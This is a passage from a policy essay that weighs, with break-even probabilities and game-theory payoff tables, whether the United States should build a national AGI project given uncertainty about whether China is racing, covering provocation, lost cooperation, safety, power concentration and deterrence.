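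Suppose an official who puts the probability of a Chinese race at 26%, the figure reached earlier, receives a new intelligence assessment that China is racing. If the assessment is as reliable as those of 1957 and 1958, the probability rises to 28%. If it is as reliable as those of the 1960s, it rises to 77%. The break-even probabilities in the last section were 39% and 68%, so the official should ignore the warning in the first case and build in the second, even if the two documents use exactly the same words. (The calculation assumes that the assessment draws on evidence the official has not already counted.)

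Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. American analysts could check several years of nuclear forecasts against what countries actually did. No agency has yet been able to check a judgement about a country's AGI plans this way, so an official has little basis for assigning a ratio as high as 9.6 to a confident warning about China.

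## What building costs if China is not racing

The examples so far have mostly set F, the loss from a false alarm, at 30. Its real size depends on what a national project would add to American companies' own efforts to build AGI, so F excludes any danger those companies would create by themselves. Any good the project would do even without a Chinese rival makes F smaller.

### Provocation

The United States could start a race by preparing for one that does not exist. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less secure, and the other state responds.

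Suppose Washington announces a project because it fears a Chinese AGI. Its aim is defensive, but a system strong enough to guarantee American safety would also be strong enough to dominate China. Chinese leaders can't tell which the Americans want, and even if they trusted this president, they would have to worry about the next one. So they start their own programme as insurance. American analysts then discover it, mistake it for evidence that China was racing all along, and recommend going faster.

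American advocates have made it harder to believe that a US project would be defensive. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei, who wrote in 2024 of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Jervis thought the security dilemma was most dangerous when nobody could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and attackers had the advantage over defenders. Six experts discuss how far this applies to AGI in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are almost impossible to tell apart. James Fearon doubts that AGI would give attackers much of an advantage against a country with nuclear weapons. To disarm such a country, an attacker would have to find all its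 submarines and mobile launchers at about the same time, using a plan it could not test beforehand.

If Chinese leaders agree with Fearon, an American project should frighten them less, though American leaders who agree with him also have less reason to want one. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. A US government that promoted its project as the way to dominate the world would encourage Chinese leaders to believe that it was.

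Restraint can be dangerous too. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted the spiral model, in which each side's precautions alarm the other, with a deterrence model, in which an aggressive rival takes restraint for weakness and presses on. The usual examples are Europe before 1914 for a spiral and the appeasement of Hitler for failed deterrence. Which model fits depends largely on what the rival wants. The spiral model should usually fit a false alarm better, because China is not racing. The deterrence model still has some force, because China might start racing later if the US seemed slow and AGI looked close.

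If the spiral model is right, Chinese efforts should grow after American pressure and ease after American restraint. If the deterrence model is right, they should grow when the United States holds back. The record is mixed:

- After Washington restricted chip exports in 2022, China worked much harder to make its own chips. This looks like a spiral, although Beijing had wanted to be self-sufficient in chips for years.
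- After Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Chinese companies wanted to buy them, but their government discouraged purchases. This supports Mueller's warning that reputations change slowly and that restraint may not reassure a rival very much.
- By mid-November 2026, two months after American companies pledged to slow down, Moonshot and Alibaba had both brought out new models. This looks like the deterrence model, but they had probably begun work on those models before the pledge.

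### What a project might trigger in Beijing

The writer Benjamin Todd published notes from conversations he had during two weeks in China, where he found plenty of skill but little money or political will behind AGI. Most people could not tell him what might change that. One suggestion was that the fastest way to get the Chinese government to take AGI seriously would be a high-profile AI project led by the American state, especially if its explicit goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could easily defeat their own purpose. He thought the United States would do better to stay quiet if it wanted to keep its lead, and would need much stricter export controls if it built a project anyway.

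This is weak evidence. It consists of one suggestion about a hypothetical event, and most of the people Todd met had no answer. Visitors to China also tend to meet an unusual group of people. The host of *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast series about a different trip, acknowledges speaking mostly to people who knew English, attributes nothing to anyone by name, and jokes that confidence about China peaks after about a week. Chinese researchers might also want a Western visitor to think that an American project would backfire. The idea is obvious enough that someone would probably have suggested it even if it were false.

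Beijing's actions provide better evidence, but not much of it. In the nine months after the USCC called for an AGI project in November 2024, Xi told the Politburo to win the advantage in AI and the State Council issued its AI+ policy. Four months after Trump launched the Genesis Mission, China promised in its new five-year plan to explore paths to general AI. Neither American step led to a visible Chinese crash programme, so talk of a Manhattan Project was apparently not enough to start a race. But the commission's proposal was not binding and the Genesis Mission is about science, so Beijing has not yet had to respond to a real American AGI project.

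The United States has already provoked China without a project. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policy under President Biden came to focus on slowing China down by restricting its access to chips. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and think the story of a race could itself push China into one. Beijing can still dismiss such words as politics or marketing, but a national project would add money and a formal commitment to them.

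A successful project might provoke China more than an announcement would. Gwern, in *winning arms races*, argues that once the Americans had the atomic bomb, everyone else was bound to want one, though Soviet work on a bomb had begun during the war. China could react the same way to AGI built by a private American company. A project therefore adds the most provocation in the years before AGI arrives, when Beijing might otherwise have paid little attention.

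### Lost cooperation

A project could also damage the AI safety talks that Trump and Xi restarted this year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later he announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

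These gains are modest. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The talks could lead to something more valuable, such as joint research on how to make advanced AI do what its developers intend. Rendall and colleagues think such research might succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail. The research would help whichever country deployed superintelligence first.

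The talks also help Washington avoid false alarms. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials believe the talks provide valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If a project ended the talks, American officials would know less about Chinese AI and would take longer to discover that they had been wrong about a race.

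A project might not end the talks, because they have already survived a good deal of friction. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an unusually warm meeting on 19 November, the day the new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test that goodwill, so the two countries might lose some cooperation even without a project. A project would add secrecy, and American officials could hardly compare testing methods with China if both the models and the tests were military secrets.

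A project's effect on verification is harder to judge. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors could not check its military uses without seeing a country's industrial and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verifying a project to build superintelligence. They expect it to be separate from civilian AI and the rest of the economy, and inspections have worked best on programmes like that.

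Both views could be right. One huge, declared project would be easier to inspect than AI development spread across many companies, but only if the government let inspectors in, and it probably wouldn't if it thought it was in a race.

### Less time and openness for safety research

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways racing makes AI less safe. It leaves less time to work out how to control advanced systems, draws people and money away from that work, and encourages developers to loosen restraints. It also promotes secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

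Private companies have many of the same incentives. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that commercial rivalry is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. A government that merged the leading companies would end their rivalry, and the merged project might be more careful than they were. If the government instead set up its own project alongside them, it would add another competitor.

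Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead leaves time for safety work should apply best if China is not racing, because the American lead would then be safer than anyone in Washington realises, and the project could spend months or even years on safety without being overtaken. But its directors would not know that, so they would hurry. Much of the harm from hurrying would last only as long as the mistake did, provided that someone kept checking the evidence about China and the directors were willing to slow down. That willingness can't be assumed, because the Manhattan Project carried on after its leaders learned that there was no German bomb.

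Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, argues for speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have and can easily miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. If she is right, a fast project might make war by mistake less likely, but only if it were also open. The project Aschenbrenner proposed would not meet that condition, because he wanted it partly to keep secrets from China.

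Even a small reduction in safety could outweigh most of the project's other downsides. Suppose losing control of AI would be ten times as bad as a racing China getting AGI first. A project that raised the probability of losing control by one percentage point would then do a tenth as much expected harm as if China were certain to get AGI first.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that China or Russia might attack an American superintelligence project before it was finished, fearing that the resulting system would undermine their nuclear deterrents. Either country could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, and hope that the conflict stayed short of all-out war.

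Several researchers at RAND think an attack is unlikely. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to strike. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of it than they do. With that plan, China would want to steal American research, and an attack would disrupt the research it wanted to steal.

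An attack is even less likely in a false alarm. Chinese leaders who are not racing probably don't expect AGI to give anyone a decisive advantage, so they have little reason to start a war over it unless the project changes their minds. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that AI companies have a strong incentive to oversell it to attract investment, and that they are louder than the government.

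A national project could make the American AI industry easier to attack. The industry is hard to cripple now because it is large and spread across many companies and sites. If the government gathered the best chips and researchers in a few places, an attacker would need to hit fewer targets. Those sites would probably be better defended, though, and an attack on a government site would be more likely to bring retaliation than quiet sabotage of a company's data centre.

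Some of the danger would exist even without a project. Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. They also note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments could each enter a crisis believing it had the advantage. Systems built by private companies would cause the same confusion, though they would perhaps cause less fear.

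Burdette and Demelash find that a country is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. If China is not racing, the country with the monopoly would probably be the United States, so the greater danger might be that Washington attacks a Chinese programme that is catching up. A president could also order such an attack after a private company had built AGI, but would be more likely to do so after a costly national effort to get ahead of China.

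### Concentration of power at home

An AI system that could dominate foreign countries would also give whoever controlled it extraordinary power at home. Katzke and Futerman think such power would probably be incompatible with the checks and balances of American democracy. Racing would make the problem worse, because the government would have to move fast and in secret, without consulting the public. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also create a dictator in the United States.

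Private development could also concentrate power. If one company built AGI well ahead of the others, its chief executive would have enormous power without having been elected. But as long as several companies are close together, each limits what the others can do, and the government can regulate them all. A national project would remove those rivals and give the technology to the government, which is supposed to restrain private power and already commands the army. Most of this risk therefore comes from the project itself, although Congress and the courts could reduce it if they had real authority over how officials used the system.

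### Money

The USCC did not say how much its proposal would cost. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project took a share of American GDP equal to about $120 billion today. Four American companies planned to spend more than five times that much in 2026.

The government would be buying many of the same things as those companies, and some of its spending would replace theirs. After a false alarm it could sell or rent out the data centres, although AI chips lose value quickly. The military priority rating in the commission's proposal would have a less visible effect, making other buyers wait longer for chips and electrical equipment. The money spent is probably the least serious drawback, unless the project needs the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected.

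### Benefits that do not depend on China

Better security against theft would be useful even if China were not racing. A China content to follow the leader would still have strong reasons to spy on American laboratories, as would other governments and criminals. Mueller notes that private companies can resist measures that slow them down if they aren't convinced of the need, and that the government has limited influence over them. In a national project, officials could impose those measures.

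Officials would also know what the most capable systems could do and could stop a training run that looked dangerous. They now depend heavily on voluntary promises, such as the companies' pledge in September to slow down. The benefit to the public is less clear, because a secret project might answer to only a handful of officials and members of Congress.

The government could get many of these benefits by securing and overseeing the companies without trying to build AGI itself. It could also prepare against enemies' AI-enabled weapons without a national project. Frelinger and Mueller recommend such preparation alongside resilience. F therefore depends on what the project would replace. A project has real advantages in security and oversight over today's lightly regulated companies but few over well-regulated ones, so F is higher if the alternative is well-regulated companies.

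### Adding up the costs

The table gives rough estimates of the size of each effect, compared with leaving AGI to private companies under today's rules. It uses the same scale as earlier, where China racing and getting AGI first is a loss of 100 for the United States.

| What a project adds if China is not racing | How much would happen anyway | Price of the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful work on safety | Much of it, because companies hurry too | 10 |
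| Concentration of power at home | Some | 5 |
| War and sabotage | Some | 2 |
| Lost cooperation with China | Some | 2 |
| Money | Most of it | 1 |
| Better security and oversight | Little without new rules | −5 |
| Total, leaving out provocation | | 15 |

The 10 for safety comes from the single percentage point in the earlier example. The 5 for concentrated power assumes that a project makes lasting authoritarian rule in the United States five percentage points more likely, and that such rule would be as bad as a racing China getting AGI first. The 2 for war assumes half a percentage point more risk and a war four times as bad as either of those outcomes. The other figures are guesses. Provocation is missing because its expected harm depends on how likely China is to respond.

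With F at 15 and M at 47, the earlier figure for an official who thinks a close Chinese second is as bad as a Chinese win, the break-even probability is 24%. That is just below the earlier estimate of 26% for the probability that China is racing, so the official would build. If provocation added only 2 to F, the break-even probability would rise to 27% and the official would not build. (This keeps M fixed, although some of these costs would also arise in a real race and would make M smaller.)

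The harm to safety has the largest effect on the total. If merging the companies ended their rivalry and made losing control one percentage point less likely, that harm would change from 10 to −10 and the total would fall to −5. The project would then be worth building even if China were not racing, unless the harm from provocation exceeded 5.

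## What not building costs if China is racing

M, the loss from a missed race, is only the harm that a national project would have prevented. It is smaller than the full harm of China getting to AGI first, because China might win despite a project, or lose without one, since American companies would be trying to build AGI anyway. M therefore depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be and how much less likely a project would make it.

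### Why losing could be a disaster

*The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, makes the fullest case that a Chinese victory would be a disaster. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI were improving itself quickly.

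Aschenbrenner also thinks an authoritarian winner could make its rule permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can disobey or stage a coup. Robots programmed to obey one leader would do neither, and AI systems could check every citizen for signs of disloyalty. Free societies can discover and correct their mistakes, and he worries that a permanent dictatorship would end that process, not just that its values would be worse than America's.

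A lead would also give the United States time to work on safety. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months at the most dangerous moment, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable, but a two-month lead would leave it no time to spare. Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could provide this time instead, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He thinks Cold War arms control was more stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more.

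Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. He expects it to mobilise once AGI looks close, and wants Americans to plan for a full-scale Chinese effort. But even if China does mobilise, M is large only if AGI would give China a lasting, decisive advantage and a national project would do much to prevent that.

### Whether AGI would overcome nuclear deterrence

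If China got AGI first, the United States would still have its nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could neutralise them. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Fearon replies, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, that the defender could counter each of these. It could add decoys, isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and make some moves at random so that no intelligence could predict them. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered another way. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

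Nuclear weapons also limit what a richer country can do to a poorer one. Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can therefore hold out if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and the United States has not been able to force it to give them up. By the same reasoning, China could not safely invade the United States even if AGI made it far richer.

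This argument is stronger for American territory than for American allies. China might be willing to risk more over Taiwan than the United States would. Fearon accepts that AI could help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on the island. A government might also not finish its countermeasures in time if AI produced decades of military progress in a year or two.

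Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But he argues that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much power.

Neither side can prove its case, because Aschenbrenner relies partly on inventions nobody can yet describe and Fearon on the difficulty of a task nobody has attempted with such tools. An official could reasonably think a decisive advantage is possible but far from certain. If China won without gaining one, the United States might lose markets, influence and perhaps Taiwan, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the losers might catch up in time.

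### How long a lead would last

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a range of outcomes, from one where competitors soon catch up to one where the first project becomes, in effect, a world government. The outcome depends largely on how easily others can copy the leader.

Aschenbrenner thinks copying would be easy under today's security. He says a rival could learn the main algorithmic ideas behind AGI in an hour-long call, even without stealing a model's weights. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

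If leads are easy to lose, a Chinese lead might not last either. American companies would then be the followers, but they would know that AGI was possible and have far more computing power than China. China might guard its secrets better than American companies do, but it would probably struggle to stay ahead for long if other developers could work out its methods.

The case for a project seems to need a lead that is easy to lose before AGI and almost impossible to overcome afterwards. Both could be true if AI started improving itself very quickly once it reached human level. A two-month lead could then become a huge gap in ability, and a stolen model would soon be out of date. If AI improved more slowly, narrowly losing the race would be much less serious.

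Turning a lead into military power would also take time. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need factories, supplies and thousands of decisions about how to use it. If that took two years, a six-month lead might end before China had many of the new weapons.

### What the winner would do next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks supporters of a race what the United States would do after winning. Suppose it gets AGI a year or two before China, and Chinese leaders see that AGI is possible and start a crash programme. The United States could launch cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects, or seek a United Nations ban on rival AGIs and bomb Chinese sites to enforce it. It could also share the technology with China, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth.

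The United States had a similar problem after 1945. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. An attack might have preserved the American monopoly, but Gwern thinks it was never going to happen. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. Gwern also rejects asking the AGIs for a plan, because they might only suggest options the government had already refused.

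Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clearly going to win decisively. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He compares this to the nuclear non-proliferation regime. But countries did not agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, when five of them already had the bomb, and it did not disarm any of the five. A China that expected to have its own AGI within a year would have little reason to sign such a deal unless the United States threatened to use force. Aschenbrenner's example of a healthy lead is two years, and the American lead is now a matter of months.

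The winner could also use its lead for defence, by securing computer networks and preparing for new biological weapons. Aschenbrenner wants a project to do this too. This work would require no attack on China or agreement with it, and the benefits would last even if China caught up. But the government could probably do much of this work with an AGI bought from a private company.

A more persuasive reply to Gwern is that the United States needs to win mainly to keep China from getting a lead. Even if an American president might do nothing dramatic with an extra year, a Chinese leader might use it to seize Taiwan. M is about what China would do, so this reply does not require an American plan for dominance. Supporters must still explain how China would turn a one-year lead into lasting control while the United States had nuclear weapons and was close behind.

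### What a project would add to private efforts

Losing the race would be terrible, but that would not justify a project that did not affect who won. The United States already has the world's leading private laboratories, and they invest much more than did the wartime and space programmes that the project's supporters use as models.

The Congressional Research Service (2009) found that the Apollo programme cost about 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year, the same share as the Manhattan Project. In the table below, the figures for American business investment come from Klein's *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026), and the worldwide figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

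| Spending | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme, peak year | 0.4% |
| US business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings, 2009–2024 average | 1.3% |
| The same, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |
| Worldwide AI capital spending, 2026 | about 3% |

Klein's figures include computers unrelated to AI, but the increase over the earlier average is 1.2% of GDP, three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost in total, after adjusting for inflation. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five technology companies could spend up to $828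 billion this year, and that investors are getting nervous. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, government money would matter much more.

#### Speed and computing power

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives the best estimate of how much a project could speed up AI development. It considers a project that pools private computing power and spends up to $244 billion a year, the same share of GDP as NASA's entire budget at Apollo's peak. It concludes that such a project could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling alone would speed up progress in computing power by about a year.

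Private companies now spend far more than $244 billion a year, so a project started today would speed up AI development mainly by pooling computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together held less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 10% to 15%. Merging all five might create a lab with about four times OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, so the merger would equal roughly one year of that growth.

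A year's growth in computing power produces less than a year of AI progress, because progress also depends on better algorithms. Aschenbrenner thinks algorithms account for at least half of it. If so, pooling would lengthen the American lead by about six months at most, unless the merged researchers also found better algorithms faster. A six-month lead would become about a year, still well short of two years.

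The gain from pooling may also shrink. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of the world's computing power even without a merger. Many of the remaining chips run advertising systems and other companies' products, so taking them would disrupt work outside AI research.

The government could also help with electricity. Berg and Ho estimate that training their largest model at a single site would require 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Large power plants normally take years to build, but the government could put the project's orders ahead of others under the Defense Production Act. However, it could also use the Act to help private companies without taking over their work.

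#### Security and direction

Aschenbrenner doubts start-ups could provide the security needed, and he thinks this need is in a sense enough by itself to require a project. He wants researchers to accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. If theft is the most likely way for China to win, preventing it could reduce China's chances more than extra chips would.

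Forethought is less sure that a single project would prevent theft. The project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks. A very large project might have so many people and buildings that it would be harder to protect than the separate companies. Forethought thinks a project might do more to stop weaker thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying. The government could also impose strict security rules on the companies or provide the protection itself.

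A project would give the government more direct control over how quickly to proceed. Aschenbrenner thinks companies would find it hard to agree to slow down when safety required it, whereas a single chain of command could decide to. He is not confident that the government would make these decisions well, but he trusts start-ups less.

#### How a project could slow the United States down

Forethought warns that centralising AI development could mean more bureaucracy and less innovation. Nobody knows exactly how the first AGI will work, so one of several companies trying different methods might succeed before a single large organisation that has chosen the wrong method. Some researchers might also leave rather than accept the restrictions Aschenbrenner wants.

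Aschenbrenner's own account of the atomic bomb shows how slowly a project can start. After Einstein's letter of 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. For several months in 1941, American officials ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. The full effort began only in December of that year, and Szilárd believed official sluggishness had delayed the project by at least a year. A similar delay in merging the AI companies could cancel out everything the United States gained by pooling their chips.

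### Calculating M

These effects fit into a simple formula:

M = (q₀ − q₁) × S − R

Here q₀ is the chance that a racing China wins if the United States relies on private companies, and q₁ is the chance if the United States builds a project. S is the loss from a Chinese victory, and R is the harm the project itself would do during a real race.

Suppose S is 1,000 and F is 30. A Chinese victory is then ten times as bad as in the last section, to reflect Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent domination. This makes it as bad as losing control of AI was on that section's scale, so each percentage point a project adds to the risk of losing control adds 10 to R.

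| Effect of the project on China's chance of winning | R | M | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 5% to 3% | 0 | 20 | 60% |
| Falls from 30% to 15% | 0 | 150 | 17% |
| Falls from 5% to 3% | 20 | 0 | None: do not build |
| Falls from 30% to 15% | 20 | 130 | 19% |
| Rises from 5% to 7% | 0 | −20 | None: do not build |

The stakes are the same in the first two rows, but the break-even probability falls from 60% to 17% because the project has a much larger effect in the second. Setting R at zero in those rows favors the project, since hasty safety work and concentrated power would be problems in a real race too. In the last row, the project slows the United States down and makes a Chinese victory more likely, so the government should not build it even if it is certain that China is racing.

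Which row is closest to the truth depends partly on when AGI arrives. The earlier estimates put a racing China's chance of being first at 5% if AGI arrives by the end of 2028, and at 35% if it arrives after 2032. A project therefore has more to gain if AGI comes later, but the government would also have more time to find out whether China is racing before committing to one.

The earlier values of M, 14 and 47, rest on the assumption that a project would remove all of China's chance of winning or coming close behind. If a project would only halve that chance, M falls from 47 to 23.5. With F at 15, as in the last section, the break-even probability rises from 24% to 39%, so an official who thinks there is a 26% chance that China is racing would no longer build.

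An official who doubts that AGI would give China a decisive advantage should use a lower value for S, the expected loss from a Chinese victory. Suppose the loss would be 1,000 if AGI gave China lasting dominance and 100 if it did not. An official who thinks dominance has a 50% chance should set S at 550. If a project cuts China's chance of winning from 30% to 15%, M is 0.15 × 550, or 82.5, and the break-even probability is 27%. An official closer to Fearon's view, who gives dominance a 10% chance, should set S at 190, which raises the break-even probability to 51%.

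Someone who sets S at 1,000 because tyranny might be permanent should apply the same standard to tyranny at home. The last section assumed that a project would make lasting authoritarian rule in the United States five percentage points more likely, and counted that risk as 5. If such rule would be as bad as Chinese domination, the risk should count as 50, which raises F from 15 to 60. Even if a project halved China's 30% chance of winning, subtracting this 50 and the 10 for less careful safety work would reduce M from 150 to 90. The break-even probability would then be 40%.

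### When winning is worth little

Rendall and colleagues warn that if superintelligence escapes human control, the system may end up in charge, whichever country built it. An American victory in the race would then be no better than a Chinese one.

Suppose losing control of an American AGI would be as bad as a Chinese victory, with both harms set at 1,000. If the chance of losing control is 20%, an American victory is worth only 800 more than a Chinese one. The table shows how this affects a project that cuts China's chance of winning from 30% to 15%, with F still at 30 and R at zero.

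| Chance that an American AGI escapes control | M | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 17% |
| 20% | 120 | 20% |
| 50% | 75 | 29% |
| 90% | 15 | 67% |
| 100% | 0 | None: do not build |

A moderate risk of losing control therefore changes the break-even probability less than one might expect. The risk matters more if the project increases it, because the extra risk counts against the project even if American companies would have beaten China without help.

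Aschenbrenner partly agrees with this concern. He thinks that winning a close race would probably be a "pyrrhic victory", because neither side would have had time to make its systems safe. His argument for a project is strongest if a longer lead would greatly reduce that danger. Suppose the United States would beat China either way, but a longer lead would cut the risk of losing control from 50% to 20%. A project that provided that lead would then be worth 300 for safety alone.

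But that benefit depends on what the project's directors do with the extra time, and they would find it hard to justify pausing a programme meant to beat China. If they used the extra six months to build a more powerful system, the longer lead would do little to improve safety.

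## Allowing for China's reaction to the US choice

The break-even rule treats p, the probability that China is racing, as something the United States can estimate but not influence. But Chinese leaders will be watching Washington, and what they see may affect whether they race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can account for this. It also explains why two officials can read the same intelligence and one can find China's intentions decisive while the other thinks they make no difference.

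### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In it, police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But if both betray, both are worse off than if they had kept quiet. In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, but a hunter who expects the other to chase rabbits should chase rabbits too.

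*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates both games with nuclear weapons. Building them costs a country 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. Firing them first brings retaliation, but weaker retaliation than the rival's full force. One country's payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival does the same |
|---|---|---|
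| Do not build | 0 | −2 |
| Build | 1 | −1 |
| Do not fire | 0 | −5 |
| Fire | −2 | −4 |

(For the two "do not" rows, the right-hand column means that the rival builds or fires.)

Building gives a country the higher payoff whatever its rival does, so the decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to fire is a stag hunt, because firing gives the higher payoff only if the rival is also going to fire. With these numbers, a country should fire only if it thinks the chance of its rival firing is above 67%.

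In a prisoner's dilemma, F is negative and M is positive, so a national project is worth building at any value of p. An official who sees the AGI race this way would gain nothing from better intelligence about Chinese intentions. In a stag hunt, both F and M are positive, so the decision to build can depend on the estimate of p.

The two games also require different kinds of agreement. Each side in a prisoner's dilemma gains by cheating, so a treaty needs penalties. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat if it is confident the other is complying, so the main problem is verification.

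### RAND's model

The model by Abraham and colleagues can be either game. As before, g is a country's expected gain from accelerating, and c is the danger that both countries face if either does. The gain depends on three other numbers. A is the value to a country of getting AGI first, B is the value of coming second, and x is the chance that a country developing AGI at the normal pace beats one that accelerates, which is below 50%. Two countries going at the same pace have equal chances. If accelerating stands for building a national project, and the normal pace for leaving AGI to private companies, the expected American payoffs are:

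| | China keeps to the normal pace | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps to the normal pace | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| US accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Subtracting the upper row from the lower shows that g is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Accelerating is worth g against a China that accelerates and g − c against one that does not. If p is the probability that China accelerates, the expected advantage is:

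(1 − p)(g − c) + pg = g − (1 − p)c

This is positive when p is above 1 − g/c, the threshold given earlier. Abraham and colleagues show that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if g is larger than c and in a stag hunt if g is smaller, but they do not state the threshold.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. Then g is 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table shows the American payoffs as the shared danger grows.

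| c | Neither accelerates | Only the US does | Only China does | Both do | When the US should accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 65 | 25 | 45 | Always |
| 25 | 60 | 55 | 15 | 35 | p above 20% |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | p above 50% |
| 100 | 60 | −20 | −60 | −40 | p above 80% |

If one official puts c at 15 and another puts it at 25, they disagree only slightly, but only the second has reason to ask what China intends. The choice also depends on how much better winning is than coming second. If coming second were worth 80 rather than 20, g would fall to 5, and even with c at 15 the United States should accelerate only if p is above 67%. Doubts about whether AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even if estimates of AGI's danger stay the same.

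The model rests on several assumptions:

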